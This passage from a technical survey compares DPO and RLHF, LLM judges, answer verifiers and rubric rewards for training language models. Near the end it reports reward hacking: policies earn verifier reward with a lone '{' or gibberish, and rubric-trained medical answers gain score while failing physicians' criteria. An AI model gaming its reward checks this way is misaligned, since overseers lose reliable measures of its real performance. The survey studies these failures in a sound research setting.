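There is a reason to expect the policy to be the harder function to learn. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. The value of a token therefore depends on what is likely to follow it. For every token before the last, Shi and colleagues write this value as

$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\big(q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})/\beta\big),$$

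where $s$ is the next token and the average uses the reference model's probabilities. At the last token, $q^*$ equals the true reward. A reader may care only whether the farm summary mentions the motive. To choose the first word, though, the policy needs to know how often each possible opening leads to a summary that mentions it.

Shi and colleagues turn this into a result about finite data, for a task in which the response has just two tokens. The reward of the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit that simplicity, but the policy's target mixes the reward with the reference model's habits and may involve all $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, the squared errors in the estimated reward gaps are of order

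$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model},\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the first expression is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

The reward model achieves the first rate with an estimator that allows only $k$ active features, and finding the right ones is computationally hard. A practical estimator has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO cannot beat $d/n$ applies only once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more. At a million comparisons in the same example, the practical guarantee is about 0.0083, which is larger than the $d/n$ value of 0.001. The theorem therefore shows an advantage over DPO for the hard-to-compute estimator, but does not show whether the practical one has it too.

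To test this, they trained two ordinary neural networks, a reward model and a DPO policy, from the same starting model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The reward model learned the preferences better than the DPO policy's log-ratios did as the amount of data fell, for both safety and overall quality labels.

*Beyond RLHF* supports the same ranking but assumes instead that people's preferences reflect the probabilities of an ideal language model. The error bounds for the DPO-like and RLHF-like methods both shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but the RLHF-like method has the better bound. That method adds an entropy term to the usual objective, so the result does not directly apply to standard RLHF.

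### When the reference model favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence depends on a hidden assumption: the policy that is optimal for RLHF must itself prefer the responses that people preferred. Write $\delta_\pi$ for $\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi(y_r\mid x)$, which is positive when a policy favours the chosen response. The exact solution gives

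$$\delta_{\pi_\star}=\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{r^*(x,y_c)-r^*(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, $\delta_{\pi_\star}$ is negative. According to the paper's theorem, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi_\star}$ is positive for every pair in the data.

The farm summaries at $\beta=1$ fail this test. The reference model's odds of 1:3 give $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=-\log 3\approx -1.10$, and adding the reward gap of 0.80 gives −0.30. The RLHF-optimal policy therefore writes the motive summary only 43% of the time when it writes one of the two, even though 69% of readers prefer it. RLHF is working as intended here, because at this setting moving further from the reference model would increase the penalty more than the reward.

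DPO's result for this pair depends on the labels. If many readers compare the summaries and 69% choose the one with the motive, the DPO loss is lowest at $\delta_\pi-\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=0.8$. That again gives $\delta_\pi=-0.30$, so DPO and RLHF agree even though the condition fails. If DPO has only one comparison and treats it as certain, the loss keeps falling as $\delta_\pi$ grows, and the policy moves towards never writing the plot-only summary. RLHF with the true reward would still stop at $\delta_\pi=-0.30$.

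Yang and colleagues' proof that the methods diverge relies on this second case. But the same divergence occurs at $\beta=0.1$, where $\delta_{\pi_\star}$ is 6.90 and their condition holds, and their calculation there would work equally well for any pair that satisfies the condition. The methods diverge because labels are treated as certain, and a reward model trained on that single label would also widen its reward gap indefinitely. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that the equivalence depends on which response the RLHF-optimal policy prefers.

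Their account of how training can stall is more convincing. The size of DPO's update on a pair is proportional to $\sigma\big(-\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta}-\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})\big)$. This weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. In the farm example at $\beta=1$, the weight has halved by the time the policy gives the two summaries equal probability.

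The effect can be much larger in practice. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and $\beta=0.1$, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition. The reward gap contributed only 0.20 on average, while $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69. For a pair with $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ one standard deviation below zero, DPO's weight would drop from 0.5 to about 0.009 before the policy gave both responses equal probability. Some of this spread probably reflects length, because a longer response usually has a lower total probability regardless of quality.

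The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a margin to the DPO loss so that the updates stay strong for longer. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational answers, from 25.1% to 26.6%. The benefit was larger when the reference model was deliberately trained on rejected responses, with win rates of 24.3 to 27.6%, compared with 15.5 to 17.2% for DPO. The method does not restore the equivalence with ordinary RLHF, because it pushes the policy towards the chosen response even where the RLHF optimum would favour the rejected one.

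### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues investigate why two-stage online training beat offline methods such as DPO in several earlier comparisons, even though the equivalence theorems suggest that a separate reward model is wasteful. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data and starting model used to train it, and the policy's own samples add no human judgements.

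Their main experiment trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize forum posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons. To keep the training loss the same, they also used DPO for the second stage of the online method. The policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. They call this online DPO, but its labels come from the learned reward model, whereas Shi and colleagues' version receives new preference labels.

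*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one, over 600 test prompts and three training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | not reported |
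| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the starting model took the same number of training steps as one pass of offline DPO, and its win rate was about six points higher. A single win rate on 600 prompts has a standard error of about two points, so this gap is unlikely to be noise, though the small difference between the two online results for the larger model may well be. The online method also did better when Swamy and colleagues measured the training objective instead of using GPT-4o's judgments.

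Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a network can learn what counts as success just by learning that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others. To learn a policy directly, it needs evidence about which way to turn at every point. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the same comparisons may be enough to train a model to judge summaries well but not to write them well.

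The reinforcement learning stage then considers only policies that are optimal for a simple reward function. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF gives the same result as fitting the policy directly to preferences within that restricted set, provided that the policy network can represent every policy in it. Nobody knows how to impose that restriction in practice without first learning the reward. Turning a reward function into a policy requires reinforcement learning, so a simple reward function may correspond to a complicated policy. This is why matching classes of reward functions and policies can differ in how hard they are to learn.

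One result supports the claim that summaries are easier to judge than to write. Making the policy larger improved its summaries, but a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was about as good as one with 6.9 billion at picking the best of several summaries, even when the larger policy had written them.

### Rival explanations

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers five other explanations for the advantage of online training. One is that the policy's own samples are valuable in themselves. The objection is that their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data, so they add no information about what people prefer. This theoretical argument does not rule out a practical benefit from training on those samples.

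The researchers accept that online methods may also do better partly because they stay closer to the reference model. But the online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation, and earlier work had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap.

Extra samples might instead make the optimisation easier, even if they are logically redundant. In a test of this idea, nearly tripling the training set with new prompts, labelled by the same reward model, raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

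The advantage of online DPO also did not depend on varied training data, which reward models might be better at using. The researchers built a narrower dataset, with summaries only from the starting model and labels from GPT-4o. Offline DPO reached 56.8% on this dataset, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%.

The last alternative explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, and the evidence is consistent with this. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained as reward models, with likelihoods of 0.593 and 0.567 at the smaller size. Policies trained with DPO scored 0.526. The ordinary reward models were also the best at choosing among new summaries. But this difference already appears on familiar data, so better generalisation does not explain where it comes from. If reward models have a simpler function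 to learn, that would explain the difference on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Razin and colleagues' finding about reward variance can't explain the gap in these experiments either, because the policy trains only on the pair of responses that the reward model ranked best and worst, not on their scores.

### Removing the advantage of judging

If this account is right, online training should stop helping on tasks where judging an output is as hard as writing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this in two ways. The first test used two-word summaries, which require little planning. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO won 23.2%, a much smaller gain than with full summaries.

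The second test used ROUGE-L, a standard measure, to score each summary by its overlap with a hidden human-written summary. Perfect judging would require access to the hidden text, and a model with that access could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

Both results match the prediction, but the second has other possible explanations. A reward model without access to the hidden text may rank responses poorly, and training on its rankings would then achieve little. Shi and colleagues cite the same result to support their own theorem that online DPO adds little when the policy network is too limited.

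If writing is harder than judging because it requires planning, the advantage of a separate reward model should grow in long conversations and in agent tasks with many steps. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes this prediction but tests only summaries of at most 53 tokens, so longer tasks would provide a stronger test.

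## Using a language model's rating as the reward

If judging a response is easier than writing one, a general language model may judge well enough to supply the reward without any training on preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* calls this method direct RLAIF. A prompted language model replaces the reward model and rates every response the policy writes during training.

### From token probabilities to a score

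The prompt for summaries contains rating instructions, the original post and the summary, and ends with the cue "SCORE:". The judge does not have to write a number. The training program reads the probability that the judge assigns to each score from 1 to 10 as its next token, rescales these ten probabilities to add up to one, and computes the expected score:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y).$$

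It then maps the result onto a range from −1 to 1 and uses it as $r(x,y)$ in the training objective.

Suppose the judge assigns these probabilities to the two farm summaries:

| Summary | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot only | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6 | 6.4 |
| With the motive | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 6 | 6.7 |

The most likely score is the same for both summaries, so the policy would learn nothing from the difference between them. If the judge samples one score for each summary, the motive summary scores higher 43% of the time, ties 33% and scores lower 24%. Sampled scores are right on average, but the judge would have to rate each summary about 15 times to reduce the noise in the difference to the size of the gap between their expected scores, which is 0.3. Using the expected score as the reward gives the full gap from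 a single pass.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score with the most likely score, using four judges and two sets of human-labelled response pairs. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B rated RewardBench responses one at a time, using the expected score raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. The most likely scores tied on 35% of those pairs, and the expected score picked the right response in 69% of the ties. Widening the scale from 9 points to 99 still left 24% of pairs tied. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with the labels and did not train policies on the scores.

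The calculation goes wrong if a score takes more than one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that scored from 0 to 100 and whose first output token was almost always a single digit, so this method would have counted a score of 85 as 8. A 1–10 scale has the same problem with any model that splits 10 into two tokens, because the best responses would count as 1s.

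### Direct scoring compared with a distilled reward model

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested direct scoring on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. The judge was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the policy. For summaries, the researchers also trained a policy in the ordinary way, with a reward model that had learned from the preferences of an equally small judge. Human evaluators ranked the results:

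| Comparison on summaries | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring against the fine-tuned starting model | 74% | 65% |
| Distilled reward model against the fine-tuned starting model | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring against distilled reward model | 60% | 56% |

The judge, the reward model and the policy were all the same size in this comparison, so a larger scorer cannot explain the advantage. The policy trained by direct scoring with the small judge also did three points better against the starting model than the paper's main distilled policy, whose labels came from the much larger PaLM 2 Large. However, nobody compared those two policies directly.

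However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of skipping distillation. The distilled reward model learned from the judge's choices between two summaries, made after writing out its reasoning, whereas in direct scoring the judge rated one summary at a time and gave no reasoning. PaLM 2 Extra-Small was poor at comparing summaries. In 56% of pairs, it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the order, and averaging two such answers can produce a label that favours neither summary. Direct scoring avoids this problem because the judge sees only one summary. The distilled reward model could also become less accurate as the policy changed. A cleaner test would be to train a reward model on the judge's 1–10 ratings and compare it with using those ratings directly.

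On helpful dialogue, the policy trained with direct scoring beat the starting model in 66% of comparisons. The judge and the starting policy had the same weights, so the policy improved without help from a stronger model. The researchers did not train a same-size distilled policy for this task.

### Rating responses singly or together

Direct RLAIF is *pointwise*, meaning that the judge scores one response at a time. A *pairwise* judge compares two responses and either picks one or scores both, while a *listwise* judge scores or ranks a larger set. According to *EvoRS* (2026), pairwise judging is often more stable when responses differ only slightly, but it is sensitive to the order of the responses and takes more computation.

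*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extra judgements help. The judge and the starting policy were both Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Training used 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and the policy wrote eight responses to each. In the pairwise runs, the judge saw each pair in both orders and scored both responses from 0 to 10. A response's reward was its average score. Another version used fewer judgements by comparing every response with one randomly chosen "pivot" response. The last three columns give win rates on two tests of open-ended answers.

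| Judging method | Judgements per prompt | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard 2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | none | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Pointwise | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pairwise with a pivot | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All sets of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

Comparing all pairs beat pointwise rating on every test but took seven times as many judgements. On the hard prompts, neither pointwise rating nor the pivot method improved on the starting policy.

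Comparisons do less well in studies that measure agreement with human labels. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ten judges on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness in *Direct Advantage Regression*. For every judge and task with usable results, pointwise ratings matched human choices more often than pairwise choices did. The gap ranged from tiny to large. On harmlessness, Llama-3.1-405B agreed with people 81.6% of the time with ratings and 60.3% with pairwise choices. Position again affected the pairwise choices, which agreed with people 69.3% of the time when the preferred response came second and 63.0% when it came first. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better with pairwise judging, while smaller models often did better with pointwise ratings.

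*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found the opposite on descriptions of a simulated lander. Both of its judges compared descriptions more accurately than they scored them. The stronger judge gave so many 0s and 9s that half the pairs tied, but only 2.7% tied when it ranked the descriptions instead.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how many comparisons each response gets. He and colleagues asked for one choice in each order. In Aggarwal and colleagues' all-pairs runs, each response took part in 14 comparisons, and averaging over them would cancel some of a weak judge's errors. A score from comparisons also depends on the other responses in the group, so a mediocre summary can score well among poor ones. This does little harm when the algorithm only compares responses to the same prompt, but it makes the scores a poor guide to whether the policy is improving over time.

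### Finer ratings and written reasoning

Ties matter because many training algorithms use only the differences between rewards. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the scores are equal, the group provides no signal. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. They compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10.

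Ratings reduced ties in all eight training settings and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward needs to give responses well-separated scores as well as rank them correctly. Many differences between policies were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence for finer ratings is modest.

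Asking the judge to reason before rating can undo some of the benefit of an expected score, because a judge that has argued for a 6 puts most of its probability on 6. Wang and colleagues found that a short explanation before the rating cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Using expected scores, Llama-3.1-8B was 72.7% accurate with an explanation and 79.3% without one. Explanations were more useful when a small judge had to choose between two responses. Judges trained to reason through reinforcement learning are a different case, discussed later.

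Zhang and colleagues also varied the position of the explanation. In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it. The suggested reason is that a weak judge's faulty explanation can pull its verdict in the wrong direction. That could explain why verdict-first beat explanation-first, but not why it also usually beat a verdict with no explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation cannot change a verdict that comes before it. The advantage over a verdict alone must therefore come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

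### A frozen judge or a trained one

A developer can use an existing model as the judge or first train it to judge. Aggarwal and colleagues did both for mathematics problems, without showing the judge the correct answers. To train a judge, they sampled solutions from the starting policy, had a stronger model label each one correct or incorrect, and rewarded the judge for matching those labels. They then froze the judge and used it to train a Qwen3-1.7B policy. The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions, which was 35.2% before training.

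| Judge | Prompted only | Trained on the starting policy's solutions | Trained on another model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8% | 37.8% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9% | 43.4% | 41.1% and 40.4% |

Training helped only the larger judge, and only when it used the starting policy's own solutions. The gain of 1.5 points is small for competitions with about 30 problems each. The judge's size mattered more than its training. A judge trained on the starting policy's solutions may also become less accurate as the policy changes, a problem that direct RLAIF was meant to avoid.

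A judge only has to be trained once. *REAL* (2026), a method for training pointwise judges, took 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 for one with 32 billion.

### The running cost

Running the judge also takes compute for every response. A judge that scores a response without reasoning first needs one forward pass, like a reward model, but usually through a larger network and with a longer prompt. Reasoning adds tokens, which the judge must generate one by one, and comparing responses adds more calls.

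*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the extra compute used when gpt-oss-120b judges each round of a search agent's work. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four for standard GRPO, so it used two-thirds more GPU time.

Part of the overhead of using a judge is time spent waiting for scores, which better scheduling can reduce. *SeekJudge* (2026), a judge for agents that operate a computer, can start work before all the agents in a round have finished, which cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round. *RollPacker* (2025) puts the judge and the policy on the same GPUs and computes rewards while the policy is still writing its longest responses. This gave speedups of 1.18 to 1.48 times on three models over waiting to score the responses together.

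A developer can also go back to small, specialised scorers. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check claims by breaking them into questions. A run with a 32-billion-parameter judge took 240 GPU-hours. With eight trained judges of 400 million parameters each, it took 48, plus 24 to train the judges, and the model's average accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8%. Direct scoring is therefore most attractive for short runs and changing tasks, where a separate scorer is unlikely to save more compute than its training uses.

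### Direct Advantage Regression

Direct Advantage Regression (He et al.) uses a judge's ratings without a full reinforcement learning algorithm. It still samples new responses from the current policy and has the judge rate them, but then fine-tunes the policy to imitate those responses, giving the better ones more weight.

The weights come from an objective with two KL penalties, one for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and one for moving away from the current policy $\pi_t$:

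$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

The *advantage* $A$ is a response's rating minus the average rating of the responses to the same prompt. As with a single penalty, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\Big).$$

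The next policy should be as close as possible to $\pi^*$, but the available samples come from $\pi_t$. Dividing $\pi^*$ by $\pi_t$ corrects for this and gives the weight of each sample, up to a constant:

$$w(x,y)=\Big(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\Big).$$

Training then maximises the average of $w(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is ordinary fine-tuning with each example weighted by $w(x,y)$. Unlike PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it doesn't need a second network to estimate expected rewards.

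In practice, the method divides advantages by their standard deviation across the batch and caps the weights at 20. Suppose the current policy and the reference model assign a response the same probability. With the published setting of $\alpha+\beta=0.05$, its weight reaches the cap if it is only 0.15 standard deviations above average, and is 0.05 if it is equally far below. The method therefore comes close to imitating every above-average response equally and ignoring the rest, which discards much of the detail in the ratings.

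He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on ratings from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the results with the reference model's responses:

| Method | Feedback from the judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Advantage Regression | Ratings | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four responses | Ratings | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| RLOO, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm | Ratings | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
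| PPO | Ratings | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| Online DPO | Choices between pairs | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |

Direct Advantage Regression won on all three tasks. Its margin on summaries was large, but GPT-4-Turbo may have favoured length. The method's summaries averaged 250 characters, compared with 162 for RLOO, and the best-of-four method reached nearly the same win rate with 409. The researchers also describe their PPO results as suboptimal. In a separate test with a learned reward model instead of a judge, Direct Advantage Regression scored 8.53 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and RLOO scored 8.50. This difference is well within the variation between runs.

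The learning curves are better evidence for ratings, because methods that used ratings needed only a fifth to a third as many judgements as methods that used pairwise choices. These ratings were single written scores, so expected scores might have done even better.

### The judge does not read outside feedback

None of these judges receives feedback from anyone else, including those that also see rival responses or a list of criteria. The plot-only summary's expected score is 6.4 whether a reader complains about it or praises it. The term "AI feedback" can make this easy to miss, because the only feedback in the process is the judge's own rating.

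A function $g(a,o)$ takes the reader's words into account, but it needs feedback, such as a complaint, for every response it scores. A direct judge can rate thousands of new summaries that no reader has seen, so it is easy to use in policy training.

The expected score also differs from the average that defines a constrained scorer, because it is taken over the judge's uncertainty about which number to give rather than over the feedback a response might receive. It need not equal the true reward, since even a judge that puts all its probability on 6 may still be wrong about how good the summary is.

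## Verifiers that check answers, and the losses that train them

Mathematics and programming problems often come with a known answer or a set of tests, which provide a standard that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. An answer verifier that checks responses against such a standard can accept a wrong response (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*).

### Exact rules and unit tests

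A rule-based verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer from a response, puts it in a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference answer. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject a right one, for instance when the response is "180 minutes" and the reference is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular verifiers of this kind on solutions from a strong reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only about 86% of the correct answers. One of them accepted just 47% of the correct answers to science questions. The verifiers also rejected more correct answers when a stronger model wrote them.

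*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measures how often verifiers reject correct answers. It rewrites the reference answer in a mathematically equivalent form, so any rejection must be a false negative, and no human or model is needed to settle disputes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites.

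Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs that the tests omit. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by a factor of 80, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

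Some checks test only a necessary condition, so their rejections are much more reliable than their acceptances. For example, checking whether a timetable puts two classes in one room at the same time can show that the timetable is wrong, but not that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training with such checks. A hypothesis verifier's rejections are also more reliable than its acceptances.

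### Comparing a response with a reference answer

A language model can match a response of "180 minutes" to a reference answer of "3 hours" without a special rule. Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. A policy trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check.

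*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends reference-based checking to many subjects and uses the verifier's confidence as the reward, so an uncertain match can receive a partial reward.

Language-model verifiers are more flexible than rule-based checkers, but they can make more mistakes. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

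### Training a classifier on correctness

A trained verifier learns from problems with known answers, then scores solutions to new problems without seeing the correct answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a network to predict the label and used it to pick the best of 100 solutions to each test problem. With this verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that gave a single answer. Accuracy began to fall when the verifier chose from more than 400 solutions, which the researchers attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The labels were imperfect because a solution could reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

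Let $z$ be the network's output for a solution, $\sigma(z)$ the predicted probability that it is correct, and $c$ its label, 1 or 0. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}=-c\log\sigma(z)-(1-c)\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead of cross-entropy and found that the choice made a negligible difference. Cross-entropy is computed for each solution separately, unlike the preference loss, $-\log\sigma(z_c-z_r)$, which depends on the difference between two solutions' scores.

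A GSM8K problem shows the difference. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and the other two cost $10 each with a 20% discount, so Tim saves $34. Suppose response A forgets one of the discounted services and answers $42, while response B forgets both and answers $50. A reader prefers A because it is closer. If a network currently scores A at 0.9 and B at −0.5, the two losses have these slopes:

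| Response | Answer | Current score | Slope of preference loss | Slope of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $42 | 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.71 |
| B | $50 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

A negative slope means that the next training step raises the score. The preference loss raises A's score and lowers B's, so a reward model learns to score them differently. Cross-entropy lowers both scores because both have the label 0, and an accurate verifier gives both a score near zero. Adding 5 to both scores would leave the preference loss unchanged but raise the cross-entropy on A from 1.24 to 5.90.

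When every answer in a group is wrong, an exact verifier therefore gives the policy no training signal, whereas a reward model would still favour A. That preference could move the policy towards the right answer or teach it to make more convincing mistakes.

The classifier's scores can be used as probabilities of correctness only for solutions like those in its training data. Developers often train it on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If the policy is right only 20% of the time, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 20% chance of being correct, assuming the solutions are otherwise similar to the training data.

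### Generative verifiers

A classifier produces its score without writing anything. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, instead trained a language model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The loss is the ordinary next-token loss on the verdict:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}=-\log p_\theta(\text{verdict}\mid x,y),$$

where the target verdict is "Yes" for a correct solution and "No" for an incorrect one. The probability of "Yes" serves as the score. If the model could output only these two words, this loss would be the same as cross-entropy on correctness, with $z$ equal to the difference between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No". It therefore teaches an absolute judgement too.

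The advantage of this format is that the model can write out its reasoning $v$ before the verdict. Training then includes the loss on the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoned}}=-\log p_\theta(v\mid x,y)-\log p_\theta(\text{verdict}\mid x,y,v).$$

To obtain good examples of reasoning, the researchers showed another model a reference solution with the right final answer and had it write explanations, then kept only those that ended in the correct verdict. The trained verifier did not see the reference solution. It wrote 32 explanations for each solution it checked, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities of "Yes".

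On the streaming problem, a classifier scored the $42 solution 0.999, but the reasoning verifier detected the missing service and scored the same solution 0.0015. On GSM8K, selecting solutions with the reasoning verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

These tests used verifiers to choose among finished solutions. When a verifier supplies the reward for training a policy, its written reasoning can become a weakness. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a generative verifier, which improved its accuracy on stored answers, and then trained a policy against it. After about 450 iterations, the policy had learned to earn rewards with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and true accuracy fell. An empty or misleading response can steer the verifier's reasoning towards "correct". A discriminative verifier, which outputs its verdict directly, did not have this problem in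 a similar run, and its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's labels. This is one comparison between particular models, but it suggests that accuracy on stored answers is as weak a guide to performance in policy training for verifiers as it is for reward models.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* divides quality into separate checks, which makes verification possible for summaries or medical advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to get a single reward from the checks. A judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall score, or it can decide each check separately and combine the results in a weighted average:

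$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the response passes check $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of the check. A rubric for the farm story might give these results:

| Check | Weight | Plot-only summary | Summary without the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the sale of the farm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions the trial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the woman sells | 2 | 0 | 1 |
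| Names the main character | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The two summaries get the same reward despite having different faults, just as they got the same score on the human raters' scale. The sum also lets easy checks make up for a hard one, so a policy that can't explain the motive can still gain reward by naming the character.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the problem in medical advice. Training Qwen3-4B on weighted rubrics raised its score on detailed medical checklists from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The incentive was visible before training, since adding the name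 of a relevant item to an answer without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

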